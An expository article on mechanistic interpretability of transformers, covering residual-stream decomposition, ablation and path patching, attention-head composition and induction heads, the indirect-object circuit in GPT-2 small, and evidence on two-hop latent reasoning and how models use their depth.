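# Simplifying assumptions in mechanistic interpretability and the cross-layer computations they miss

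## How a transformer is taken apart, and the four assumptions that make it manageable

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by finding the internal parts that produce it and working out what each part computes. Most of this research concerns language models, which take a stretch of text and assign a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. Developers choose a training procedure rather than writing the rules a model follows. Training sets the values of millions or billions of parameters, and the result is a long series of arithmetic operations with no labels to show what each one does. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the work as reverse engineering, in which researchers split the network into parts, guess what each part does, and then test the guess.

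Any part of a network can in principle affect any later part, and nobody can study all those interactions at once. So when researchers split a transformer into parts, they make four simplifying assumptions: that a computation sits in one layer, that the attention head is the natural unit, that the information passing through the model is a sum of separately readable pieces, and that components act independently. How reasonable each assumption is depends on how a transformer works.

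### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and keeps one vector (a list of *d* numbers) for each token position. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 124 million parameters and vectors of 768 numbers. It is tiny by today's standards, but a large share of the experiments on these questions used it.

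Each vector starts as an embedding, a learned list of numbers that stands for the token (GPT-2 adds a second list that stands for its position). It then passes through a stack of layers, 12 in GPT-2 small. A layer consists of an attention layer followed by a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. Each of the two computes a new vector from the current one and adds it on:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

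The running total *h* is called the residual stream. A component "reads from" the stream by multiplying it by a matrix and "writes to" it by adding a vector.

Attention layers are the only place where information moves between token positions. Each consists of several attention heads working in parallel, 12 per layer in GPT-2 small and so 144 in all. At position *i* a head outputs

$$\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right)$$

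where $x_j$ is the residual stream at position *j* as the head receives it, and softmax is a function that turns any list of numbers into positive shares adding up to one. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat the two matrices as two separate devices. The QK (query-key) circuit, $W_{QK}$, determines which earlier positions the head attends to. The OV (output-value) circuit, $W_{OV}$, determines what it copies from them. A single head handles only a narrow slice of the residual stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions.

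An MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies that position's vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers (typically four times as long), applies a nonlinear function to each number, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to length *d*. The numbers in the longer list are the MLP's neurons.

Before each attention layer and each MLP, and once more at the very end, the model normalises the vector. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm,

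$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\odot\gamma + \beta$$

with $\mu$ the mean of the vector's entries, $\sigma$ their standard deviation, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ learned. Many newer models use RMSNorm, which skips the mean. As Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, explain, one can fold everything here into the neighbouring weight matrices except the division by $\sigma$, which is nonlinear because $\sigma$ itself depends on the vector.

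At the end, the unembedding matrix turns the vector at the last position into one number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax then converts the logits into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so a single logit has no absolute meaning, and researchers usually look at the difference between two.

### Writing the output as a sum

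Since every component adds its output to the same running total, the final vector is simply the list of everything that went in:

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\Big(\sum_{r} a_{\ell,r} + m_\ell\Big)$$

with $h_0$ the embedding, $a_{\ell,r}$ the output of head *r* in layer $\ell$, and $m_\ell$ the output of that layer's MLP. For GPT-2 small this makes 157 terms: one embedding, 144 heads and 12 MLPs (ignoring constant bias terms). Standard code hides the separate heads, because it joins their results end to end and multiplies by one large matrix. But if one cuts that matrix into blocks, one per head, the algebra comes out the same, as Elhage and colleagues show.

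Unembedding is also a matrix multiplication, so it distributes over the sum. A component with output *f* therefore contributes $f\cdot(u_w-u_o)$ to the logit difference between tokens *w* and *o*, where $u_w$ and $u_o$ are the columns of the unembedding matrix for those tokens (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). This measurement is called direct logit attribution.

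As an example, suppose a toy model has a residual stream of two numbers, one attention layer with heads A and B, and then one MLP. It is given the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the correct next word is "Mary". The unembedding columns are (2, 1) for "Mary" and (0, 2) for "John", so the "Mary" column minus the "John" column is (2, −1).

| Component | Vector it adds | Contribution to "Mary" minus "John" | Same, after normalisation |
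|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (0.5, 1.0) | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Head A | (2.5, −0.5) | 5.5 | 2.2 |
| Head B | (−0.5, 0.5) | −1.5 | −0.6 |
| MLP | (1.0, −0.5) | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Sum | (3.5, 0.5) | 6.5 | 2.6 |

The last column divides by 2.5, the root mean square of the final vector (3.5, 0.5), as RMSNorm would. A logit difference of 2.6 makes "Mary" about 13 times as probable as "John". Head A raises this difference the most, and head B lowers it.

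The normalisation factor in the last column, 2.5, depends on all four components together. Removing head A from the final vector leaves (1.0, 1.0), whose root mean square is 1, so the logit difference falls from 2.6 to 1.0. This drop of 1.6 is smaller than the 2.2 that direct logit attribution assigned to head A. The method is exact only if the normalisation factor stays at its original value.

### Ablation, patching, and two kinds of effect

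Attribution of this kind only tallies each component's contribution to a single run of the model. To find out what a component causes, researchers change it and run the model again.

Ablation means replacing a component's output and seeing how the model's behaviour changes. The replacement may be zero, an average over many inputs, or the component's value on some other input. Zero is the crudest choice. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found that it gave noisy results in GPT-2 small, perhaps because later components rely on the average output as a constant. They instead used averages over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. Such an average preserves the information that a name belongs at this point, but not which name it is.

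Activation patching is a more targeted version that needs two prompts and three runs. *PatchLens* (2026) uses "The Eiffel Tower is in" as the source prompt and "The Colosseum is in" as the target prompt. Researchers run the model on both and save the activations from the source run. They then run the target prompt again, but overwrite the activation at one layer and position with the saved one. If the answer shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", the saved activation carried information about which landmark the prompt named. Whatever the two prompts share, such as being in English and stating a location, stays fixed, so the experiment doesn't test the parts of the model that handle it.

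The result of activation patching depends on the direction of copying. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes denoising, which copies activations from a clean run into a corrupted one to see what restores the behaviour, from noising, which copies them from a corrupted run into a clean one to see what breaks it. Suppose component C works only if both A and B do. Restoring A alone doesn't restore C, because B is still corrupted, but corrupting A alone breaks C. If C instead needs just one of the two, restoring either is enough, and corrupting only one has no visible effect.

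Both kinds of intervention raise the question of what else is allowed to change. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, borrow their definitions from the theory of causation. The total effect of changing a component's output from *z* to *z′* is

$$Y(\mathrm{do}(Z=z')) - Y(\mathrm{do}(Z=z))$$

where *Y* is the output of interest, "do" means setting the value by force, and everything downstream recomputes freely. The direct effect makes the same change but holds all the other components at their original outputs, so only the path straight from the component to the logits counts. An ordinary ablation measures the total effect. Direct logit attribution approximates the direct effect. A component at an earlier token position has no direct effect at all on the next-token prediction, because its output must pass through some attention head to get to the last position.

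In the toy model, the direct effect of removing head A was a drop of 1.6. But the MLP comes after head A and reads what it wrote. Say that without head A the MLP adds only (0.2, −0.1). The final vector is then (0.2, 1.4), the logit difference is −1.0, and the model prefers "John". The total effect is a drop of 3.6, more than twice the direct one. (It can also go the other way: later components sometimes make up part of the loss, which is known as self-repair.)

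Path patching sits between the two. An ordinary patch affects everything downstream, whereas path patching lets the change reach only a chosen target. Wang and colleagues introduced it to trace which heads influence which. Their version freezes the other heads but recomputes the MLPs, so influence that passes through an MLP still counts as "direct". This definition is looser than McGrath and colleagues', so direct effects measured under the two are not interchangeable.

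### The indirect object task

The Mary-and-John sentence comes from indirect object identification (IOI), the field's standard test case. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of them, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated one 99.3% of the time, and the mean difference was 3.56.

"Interpretability in the Wild" traced the behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 heads. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has already occurred. Induction heads, fed by previous token heads, supply the same information by another route. S-inhibition heads carry this information to the end of the sentence and steer attention away from "John", and name mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Negative name movers make the correct name less likely, and backup name movers take over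 the copying when the experimenter disables the regular ones. Papers refer to heads by layer and number, counting from zero, so the name movers 9.6 and 9.9 are heads 6 and 9 of layer 9.

Researchers still use the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) chose it for GPT-2 small because the answer is a single token, the templates vary in controlled ways, and there is a known circuit to compare against. A circuit is a subset of the model's components, with the connections between them, that accounts for a behaviour.

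### The four assumptions

Designers build heads and MLPs into the model, but researchers want to find features, which are properties of the input that the model represents, such as "this name has occurred before". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) loosely defines a feature as any geometric structure in the activations that predicts a concept and causally affects related behaviour. In practice, most methods look for a direction, a fixed vector that the model adds in larger or smaller amounts.

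Models seem to represent far more features than they have dimensions. The superposition hypothesis is that they do this by letting features overlap, along directions that are nearly at right angles. This does little harm as long as only a few features are active at once. Because of the overlap, a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things.

*Layer locality* is the assumption that a model computes each feature, or each step of an algorithm, within a single layer. It lets researchers study each layer separately, or pick one promising layer and ignore the rest. Sparse autoencoders are small networks that express the activations at one point in the model as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. In their usual form, they depend on layer locality and use a separate dictionary for each layer.

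*Heads as units* is the assumption that each attention head has its own identifiable function, and that researchers can assign each attention behaviour to particular heads. This reduces all the attention in GPT-2 small to 144 heads that they can list, rank and name. The IOI circuit depends on this assumption, as does most component-level circuit discovery. This includes the ACDC algorithm, which Ferrando and colleagues describe as automating the search by removing connections from the model's graph step by step.

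*Residual-stream linearity* is the assumption that the residual stream is approximately a weighted sum of fixed feature directions,

$$h(x) \approx \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,\phi_i$$

and that one can read off each strength $\alpha_i$ by projecting onto the direction $\phi_i$, without first decoding everything else. The work it saves is enormous, since measuring a feature becomes a dot product and changing one becomes an addition. Linear probes (simple classifiers that look for a concept in the activations) and steering (adding a direction to change behaviour) both depend on it, and sparse autoencoders do so for a second time.

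*Independence of components* means that a component's effect is roughly the same whatever the other components are doing, so researchers can measure effects one at a time and add them up. Testing each head in GPT-2 small on its own takes 144 experiments, while testing every combination would take $2^{144}$. Even the 26 heads of the IOI circuit have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could only sample them. Exploratory patching, which Heimersheim and Nanda describe as a sweep over the model one component at a time, relies on the independence assumption. So does attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the results of all those single patches at once.

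### Exact sums and empirical bets

Part of this is true because of how the model does its arithmetic, so no experiment could overturn it. In a standard transformer, the final vector is the embedding plus the outputs of all the components, and each attention layer's output is the sum of its heads' outputs. If the normalisation factor is held fixed, the logits split up in the same way.

The sum of the heads' outputs is exact, but it cannot show whether "what head A wrote" is a meaningful quantity or an arbitrary share of a joint product. Heads A and B in the toy model add up to (2.0, 0.0). If each had written (1.0, 0.0) instead, the MLP would have received the same input and the model would have given the same answer. Directions raise a similar problem. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, and every matrix that touches it, without changing the model's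 behaviour, so the architecture doesn't mark out particular directions as meaningful. That such directions exist, and that each has its own meaning, is an empirical assumption. Barez and colleagues list both the linear representation of concepts and superposition among the field's hypotheses, and note that neither has a rigorous proof.

The sum also describes only one run. Each term depends on the terms before it. The MLP computed its output of (1.0, −0.5) from a residual stream that contained head A's output. Removing one term may change the later ones, so predicting the effect of an ablation is a separate problem from adding up contributions on an intact run. Elhage and colleagues studied models with at most two layers and no MLPs, and set normalisation aside. They expanded the one-layer model into end-to-end paths and argued that one can reason about each path independently. The algebra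 does not justify extending that argument to a full-sized model.

Even the exact part belongs to one design. In ordinary residual addition every update enters the total with a fixed coefficient of one. *Loopback Transformer* (2026) sets this beside two newer schemes: attention residuals, which weight each earlier output by a learned amount that depends on the input, and hyper-connections, which keep several residual streams in parallel and mix them as they go. DeepSeek has put a form of hyper-connections into a large released model, according to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The state at each token position is then a stack of *n* vectors, and *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) gives the update as

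$$x_{\ell+1} = H_{\text{res}}\,x_\ell + H_{\text{post}}^{\top}\,F_\ell(H_{\text{pre}}\,x_\ell)$$

where $F_\ell$ is the layer and the three *H* matrices control the mixing. An early component's output reaches the end of such a network only after every later mixing matrix has multiplied it. Most interpretability methods assume a single residual stream, as *Ablate and Rescue* observes, and do not transfer directly to models built this way.

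## Computations built from attention heads in different layers

In a standard transformer with one residual stream, a head's output stays in the stream until a later component cancels it. A head in layer 9 can therefore read what a head in layer 2 wrote, even if no layer in between used it. When two such heads together compute something that neither computes alone, researchers call it composition. Composition is a problem for layer locality because each layer holds only part of the computation. It also makes a single head's function harder to identify.

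### Multiplying a model out into paths

Elhage and colleagues use virtual weights to describe the link between any two layers, even distant ones. If an earlier layer writes through a matrix $W_O^1$ and a later layer reads through $W_I^2$, the product $W_I^2 W_O^1$ gives the later layer's response to the earlier layer's output, as if the two were directly connected.

One can do the same for a whole model, which is called path expansion. Take a model with one attention layer, no MLPs and no normalisation. Its logits at position *i* are

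$$\text{logits}_i = W_U W_E\,t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j\le i} A^h_{ij}\; W_U W^h_{OV} W_E\, t_j$$

where $t_j$ is a vector with a single 1 marking which token stands at position *j*, $W_E$ is the embedding matrix and $W_U$ the unembedding matrix. The first term is the direct path, which skips every head. It sees only the current token, so all it can express is which token tends to come next ("Obama" after "Barack", for instance). Each of the other terms is a path through one head.

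A second attention layer brings in more single-head paths, and also paths through two heads in a row:

$$\sum_{h_1,h_2}\ \sum_{j\le k\le i} A^{h_2}_{ik}A^{h_1}_{kj}\; W_U W^{h_2}_{OV}W^{h_1}_{OV}W_E\,t_j$$

Head $h_1$ moves information from position *j* to position *k*, and $h_2$ moves it from *k* to *i*. The pair has its own attention pattern, $A^{h_2}A^{h_1}$, and OV matrix, $W^{h_2}_{OV}W^{h_1}_{OV}$, so Elhage and colleagues call it a virtual attention head. Two heads that each attend to the previous token make a virtual head that attends two tokens back. If one head retrieves the subject of its own clause and the next attends to the previous clause, together they could make a virtual head that retrieves the subject of the previous clause.

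These sums treat the attention patterns as fixed. In a thought experiment, Elhage and colleagues run the model once to record the patterns, then run it again with the patterns frozen at those values. In the second run, the logits are a linear function of the tokens, and the contributions of the paths add up to the logits. But in any layer after the first, the patterns depend on the outputs of earlier heads, and the expansion of the logits doesn't show this dependence.

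### Three ways for heads to compose

To see how earlier heads affect a pattern, one can expand the attention score in the same way. Suppose a first-layer head $h_1$ has added $W^{h_1}_{OV}y_i$ at position *i* and $W^{h_1}_{OV}y_j$ at position *j*, where *y* is the average of the embeddings it attended to. With *e* for the embeddings themselves, the score of a second-layer head is

$$x_i^\top W_{QK}x_j = e_i^\top W_{QK}e_j + \underbrace{(W^{h_1}_{OV}y_i)^\top W_{QK}\,e_j}_{\text{Q-composition}} + \underbrace{e_i^\top W_{QK}\,W^{h_1}_{OV}y_j}_{\text{K-composition}} + (W^{h_1}_{OV}y_i)^\top W_{QK}\,W^{h_1}_{OV}y_j$$

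The earlier head changes the later head's queries in Q-composition and its keys in K-composition. The last term combines the two. V-composition changes what the later head copies without changing the attention score, and this gives rise to virtual heads. A virtual head still moves information from one position to another. Q- and K-composition do more than that, because they let the model select a position based on the context around it.

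Elhage and colleagues measure how strongly two heads are set up to compose directly from the weights:

$$\text{Q: } \frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2\top}W_{OV}^{h_1}\rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2}\rVert_F\lVert W_{OV}^{h_1}\rVert_F} \qquad \text{K: } \frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2}W_{OV}^{h_1}\rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2}\rVert_F\lVert W_{OV}^{h_1}\rVert_F} \qquad \text{V: } \frac{\lVert W_{OV}^{h_2}W_{OV}^{h_1}\rVert_F}{\lVert W_{OV}^{h_2}\rVert_F\lVert W_{OV}^{h_1}\rVert_F}$$

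The Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Each score lies between 0 and 1 and is high when the later head reads from the same directions the earlier head writes to. Random matrices also overlap a little, so the score expected for random matrices of the same shape is subtracted.

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" first reported that, in its two-layer model, only K-composition with a single first-layer head stood out. A bug was later found in the code behind the diagram of composition scores. In the corrected diagram, this is still the main link, but there is more composition than first reported, and two of the second-layer heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The scores are computed from the weights alone, so they describe connections that the model could use but may not use on a given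 prompt.

### The induction head on a four-token sequence

The K-composition in that model produces induction heads, which continue a sequence that has appeared before. For example, after the tokens "red kite over red", the natural guess for the next token is "kite".

1. In the first layer, a previous token head attends from each position to the one before it. At position 2 ("kite") it copies information from position 1, so the residual stream there now also holds "the token before this one was *red*". Position 3 gets the same kind of note about "kite", and position 4 about "over".
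2. In the second layer, the induction head at position 4 forms its query from the current token, "red". It compares this query with the notes, through the K-composition term above. Only position 2 has a note that matches.
3. The induction head attends to position 2 and copies the token it finds there, which raises the logit of "kite".

Suppose a match adds 4 to the scaled attention score and everything else adds 0. The softmax then puts $e^4/(e^4+3)$, or about 95%, of the attention on "kite". Without the previous token head, all four scores are equal, so the induction head puts 25% of its attention on each position and mostly copies the wrong words.

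Neither head does this alone. The previous token head doesn't compare "red" with "red", and at position 4 it only records that the preceding token was "over". The induction head can use the token before "kite" only if another head has copied that information to the position of "kite". The usual measurements miss this dependence. Direct logit attribution gives the induction head all the credit, because the previous token head's useful output is at position 2 and has no direct path to the prediction at position 4. A map of the induction head's attention correctly shows that it attends to "kite", but not why. Gradients don't help when the induction head puts nearly all its attention on one token, as Elhage and colleagues point out, because its softmax is then saturated. Small changes to the key barely alter the attention, so the earlier "red" gets little credit.

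The mechanism also works on random tokens repeated in the same order, where ordinary word statistics don't help. This is good evidence that the heads in the small model carry out the algorithm just described, but it doesn't show how much of a large model works this way.

### Why analysts cut the paths off

GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads. With the attention patterns frozen, a path through one layer can take any of the 12 heads or skip them all, which makes 13 choices. Over 12 layers this gives

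$$13^{12} = 23{,}298{,}085{,}122{,}481 \approx 2.3\times 10^{13}$$

paths from the embedding to the logits. Just one of them is the direct path, 144 go through a single head, and 9,504 go through two. An analysis that stops at two heads therefore covers 9,649 paths, or about four in every ten billion. The average path goes through 11 heads.

Even this number leaves out how the attention scores are computed and what the MLPs do. Each attention score in the last layer depends on two vectors, each of which expands into $13^{11}$ paths, so a single score is a sum of about $3\times10^{24}$ terms. MLPs can't be expanded this way, because their nonlinearity means that an MLP's output isn't a sum of separate responses to each incoming path.

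Most of these paths might contribute almost nothing, so counting them doesn't show how much they matter. Elhage and colleagues found a way to measure their contribution without listing them. They first run the model and save its attention patterns. They then run it again with those patterns fixed, but save the heads' outputs instead of adding them to the stream, so only the direct path reaches the logits. In the next run they add these saved outputs in place of the new ones, which adds paths that pass through one head. Each further run allows one more head per path, and the fall in the model's prediction error at each step is the joint contribution of all paths of that length. For a 12-layer model this takes 14 runs, whereas testing each path separately would take trillions.

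Ignoring virtual heads lost little in Elhage and colleagues' two-layer model, where the two-head paths made only a small difference. They expected virtual heads to matter more in larger models, because the number of two-head combinations grows with the square of the number of layers and the number of three-head combinations with the cube. The test does not measure Q- and K-composition, because it freezes the attention patterns that they act on. An analyst who applied only this test to the induction head would wrongly conclude that composition hardly matters.

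### Path patching

Researchers usually test particular links between components instead of adding up all paths. Path patching tests a link by intervening on it. For example, it can test whether head A affects the prediction by changing head B's query.

The experimenter runs the model on a normal prompt and a corrupted one, and saves the activations from both. In a third run, on the normal prompt, the experimenter sets A's output to its corrupted value, holds every other head's output at its normal value, and records the query that B computes. In a fourth run, also on the normal prompt, the experimenter replaces only B's query with the recorded one and lets all later components recompute their outputs. If the logit difference drops, the link from A to B's query matters on this task.

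GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, and the earlier head in each pair can affect the later head's query, key or value, which makes 28,512 possible links. Wang and colleagues kept the work manageable by starting at the logits and moving backwards, looking at each stage only for heads that affect the ones they had already found. Their circuit for indirect object identification contains all three kinds of composition. S-inhibition heads change the queries of name mover heads, duplicate token and induction heads supply the values that S-inhibition heads move, and previous token heads affect the keys of induction heads.

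A positive result from path patching is causal evidence for a link, which composition scores can't provide. A negative result is weaker evidence. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, list the main problems with patching: it is slow, it normally needs a set of counterfactual prompts, it may miss alternative routes to the same answer, and later components may compensate for the change. A backwards search that misses a head at one stage also misses everything that feeds only that head.

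### The few directions that heads use to communicate

Path patching replaces a head's whole output, so it shows that head A affects head B without showing which part of A's output matters to B. Checking which heads write something that B can read doesn't narrow down the candidates, because nearly all of them do. Franco and Crovella looked for the small part of each head's output that B responds to.

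They use the singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into simple pieces that each pair one direction with another. Applied to a head's QK matrix, it splits the attention score into separate products:

$$x_i^\top W_{QK}x_j = \sum_{k=1}^{64}\sigma_k\,(x_i^\top u_k)(v_k^\top x_j)$$

Term *k* is large and positive only when the vector at *i* has a strong component along $u_k$ and the vector at *j* has a matching one along $v_k$. Each head in GPT-2 small has 64 such terms. Franco and Crovella treat the largest group of terms that add up to zero or less as noise and keep the rest. On 256 IOI prompts, usually at most 20 terms remained, and often just two or three. Results were similar on short extracts of ordinary text. The number depends on what the head does. Previous token head 4.11 mostly uses a single direction, while head 3.0, which detects duplicate tokens, uses many, as one would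 expect because it has to compare whole tokens.

To find which earlier heads communicate with a given head, the method projects the output of every earlier head onto the selected directions. With all 64 directions, many earlier heads seem to contribute to name movers 9.9 and 10.0, and the known circuit cannot be seen. With only the selected directions, S-inhibition head 8.6 stands out for both. Tracing back through the whole model recovered much of the known IOI circuit. The heads on the most frequent links matched the list of Wang and colleagues with 52% precision and 69% recall. Some of the mismatch may be new findings rather than errors. For example, head 2.8 attends to the verb and feeds two heads of the known circuit, and layers 7 to 9 contain a dense network of redundant links that patching had only suggested.

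Franco and Crovella then removed individual signals from the residual stream. These edits usually changed the vector's length by less than 1%, yet almost every one they tested made the model worse at the task. Doubling the signal made it better. Removing a signal from only one receiving head sometimes had a smaller effect than removing it at the source, which suggests that several heads read the same signal. Their trace covers only attention heads, and only cases where a head puts more than half its attention on one token.

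*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) developed this into ACC++, a method that traces a separate circuit for every prompt. It treats each combination of an earlier component and a direction as a possible signal, and estimates how much each signal adds to a head's attention weight on a token after the softmax. It then removes the strongest signals one by one until the head no longer attends to the token, and takes the removed signals as the explanation. An earlier version of the method ignored the softmax and produced much larger circuits, averaging 7,086 links on IOI in Gemma-2 2B, compared with 215 for ACC++.

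Finding a separate circuit for each prompt showed that the circuits in GPT-2 small fall into two groups, depending on which of the two names comes first. Name mover head 9.9 copies the answer in both groups, but it receives very different signals. When the right name comes second, four heads mark it with a feature that an automatic labeller described as "second item in a parallel pair", and head 8.6 writes the matching feature at the end of the sentence. This mechanism can't work when the right name comes first, and the model uses vaguer cues about sentence structure. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, circuits vary with the surface wording instead. A circuit averaged over both name orders, like the original IOI circuit, mixes two mechanisms that use the same heads.

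The multilingual model mGPT also uses largely the same heads for IOI in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, but part of the information those heads pass to each other is specific to each language.

It is less clear that people can read these signals in larger models. In Franco and colleagues' test, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The three models come from different developers, so size may not be the reason for the decline. Another language model judged the labels, and the test only measures whether a label does better than chance. ACC++ explains what made a head attend somewhere, but if the signal came from an MLP, it doesn't trace what made the MLP produce it, a gap that matters for long computations.

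### Two-hop recall

Combining two facts has become the main test of long-range composition, and it heavily involves MLPs. A model completing "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is" needs to get from the song to John Lennon, known as the bridge entity, and from Lennon to Yoko Ono. To do this without writing out the intermediate step, it has to do the second lookup in a later layer than the first.

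Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Hopping Too Late*, using six open models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters and a dataset of 82,020 such queries. A model can answer some of these queries without using both relations, either by guessing a famous name or by associating *Imagine* directly with Yoko Ono. They therefore excluded any query that a model could still answer with the song title or the first relation missing. To find the layer at which each entity appears, they copied the vector from a given layer into a different prompt designed to make the model describe it in words.

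| Model | Layers | Bridge entity first readable (mean layer) | Answer first readable (mean layer) | Failed queries that back-patching could fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 16.2 | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 16.9 | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 13.5 | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 30.7 | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 14.1 | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 13.5 | 62% |

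The two middle columns are for queries the models got right, with the bridge entity read at the end of the song title and the answer at the last token. The order is as expected in all six. But being able to read an entity from a vector doesn't mean that the model uses it, and the method found the bridge entity in only 46% to 75% of correct cases, depending on the model (56% for Llama 2 7B). In three of the four Llama models, the bridge entity also became readable at the last token later, on average, than the answer did. These averages don't support the simple account in which Lennon's name moves to the last token and triggers the second lookup, but they don't rule it out either, because they cover different sets of queries.

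In the back-patching experiment, Biran and colleagues took queries that a model got wrong even though it got each fact right separately, copied a vector from a later layer back into an earlier one, and let the model continue. The last column gives the results for patching at the last token. They suggest that the model resolves the bridge entity too late, after the layers that store the second fact, and that back-patching lets it use those layers once the entity is resolved. The percentages are a best case, because a query counts as fixed if any pair of layers works, and a 40-layer model has 780 pairs. If late resolution causes the failures, the bridge entity should also appear in later layers in failed queries than in correct ones, which was true in only four of the six models.

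In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) give more direct evidence for a single prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model at the time. The model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They replaced the MLPs with a more interpretable substitute and drew an attribution graph of how the substitute's features influence each other, taking the attention patterns as given. In this graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to promote "Austin". There is also a more direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin".

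Lindsey and colleagues checked the graph by intervening in the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but left the features for naming a capital mostly unchanged. When they suppressed "Texas" and switched on "California" features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is hard to explain unless the model has an intermediate step that represents the state. The experiments don't measure how much of the answer normally comes from this route rather than the shortcut, or how common such steps are. They call their cases existence proofs and say that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

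For some time, it looked doubtful that models could compose facts in general. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) starts from earlier findings that models struggle with two-hop questions when they can't write out their reasoning. More recent models do better. For *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt built questions whose parts are unlikely to occur together, such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. Guessing the most likely answer would get under 5% right. Answering immediately, GPT-4 got 9.7% of two-hop and 3.9% of three-hop questions right, while Gemini 3 Pro got 60% and 34%. Every model scored at or near chance on four-hop questions.

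Gemini 3 Pro reached these scores with the help of filler, a count from 1 to 300 placed after the question. Without it the scores were 46% and 18%. Filler adds token positions but no layers, so it can't lengthen the longest possible chain of steps. It presumably helps by letting the model do more in parallel. Greenblatt also tried putting lookup tables for all the facts into the prompt and repeating them, and Claude Opus 4.5 then managed three hops perfectly and four more than 75% of the time. So the model can chain at least four lookups when they only require matching text. Recalling facts from its weights at successive depths seems to be the hard part, which fits the explanation of Biran and colleagues. All of this is evidence from behaviour, however. It shows that composition happens and doesn't show in which layers. (Gemini's reasoning mode can't be switched off either, and there is a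 small chance that some of it went on unseen.)

### How much of a model's depth composes anything

If models often built long chains of computation, later layers should depend heavily on earlier ones all the way up. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested this, mostly in Llama 3.1 70B on grade-school maths problems. They skipped one layer at a time and measured how much this changed what each later layer added to the residual stream:

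$$\frac{\lVert c_\ell-\bar c_\ell\rVert}{\lVert c_\ell\rVert}$$

where $c_\ell$ is layer $\ell$'s normal contribution and $\bar c_\ell$ its contribution after the skip. They took the largest change over all positions and prompts, so as to catch layers that matter only occasionally.

Csordás and colleagues found that skipping one of the model's 80 layers has a large effect on later layers if it is in the first half and little effect if it is in the second, but changes the current prediction by about the same amount in either case. When they skipped a second-half layer only at earlier tokens, the effect on later tokens almost disappeared. From around the middle of the network, applying the unembedding matrix directly to the residual stream also begins to give the model's final answer. They conclude that the second half mostly refines a prediction, in steps that hardly depend on each other.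 McGrath and colleagues had already described layers as loosely coupled after their 2023 ablation study.

This conflicts less with the two-hop results than it seems to. In Llama 3 70B, a close relative with the same number of layers, both the bridge entity and the answer become readable on average before layer 40. The model would then compose the two hops in its first half, where Csordás and colleagues also find that layers build on each other. In a variant of their test, they located these dependencies by removing one layer's output from the input of a single later layer. Most pairs of layers showed little effect, but a few showed a much larger one, as one would expect from mechanisms like induction heads. In some of those pairs, the layers were far apart.

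Their stronger claim is that models don't use more depth for harder problems. They computed a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's influence on later tokens, using 20 examples for each level of difficulty. The score didn't rise with the number of hops in a question or the difficulty of a maths problem. This is evidence against models shifting their whole computation deeper when a problem needs more steps, but only weak evidence against composition, because an average over 80 layers would barely move if an extra hop used three or four of them. Measures based on the size of a whole layer's contribution may also miss signals like the one Franco and Crovella found, which changed the residual stream by under 1% and still affected the answer.

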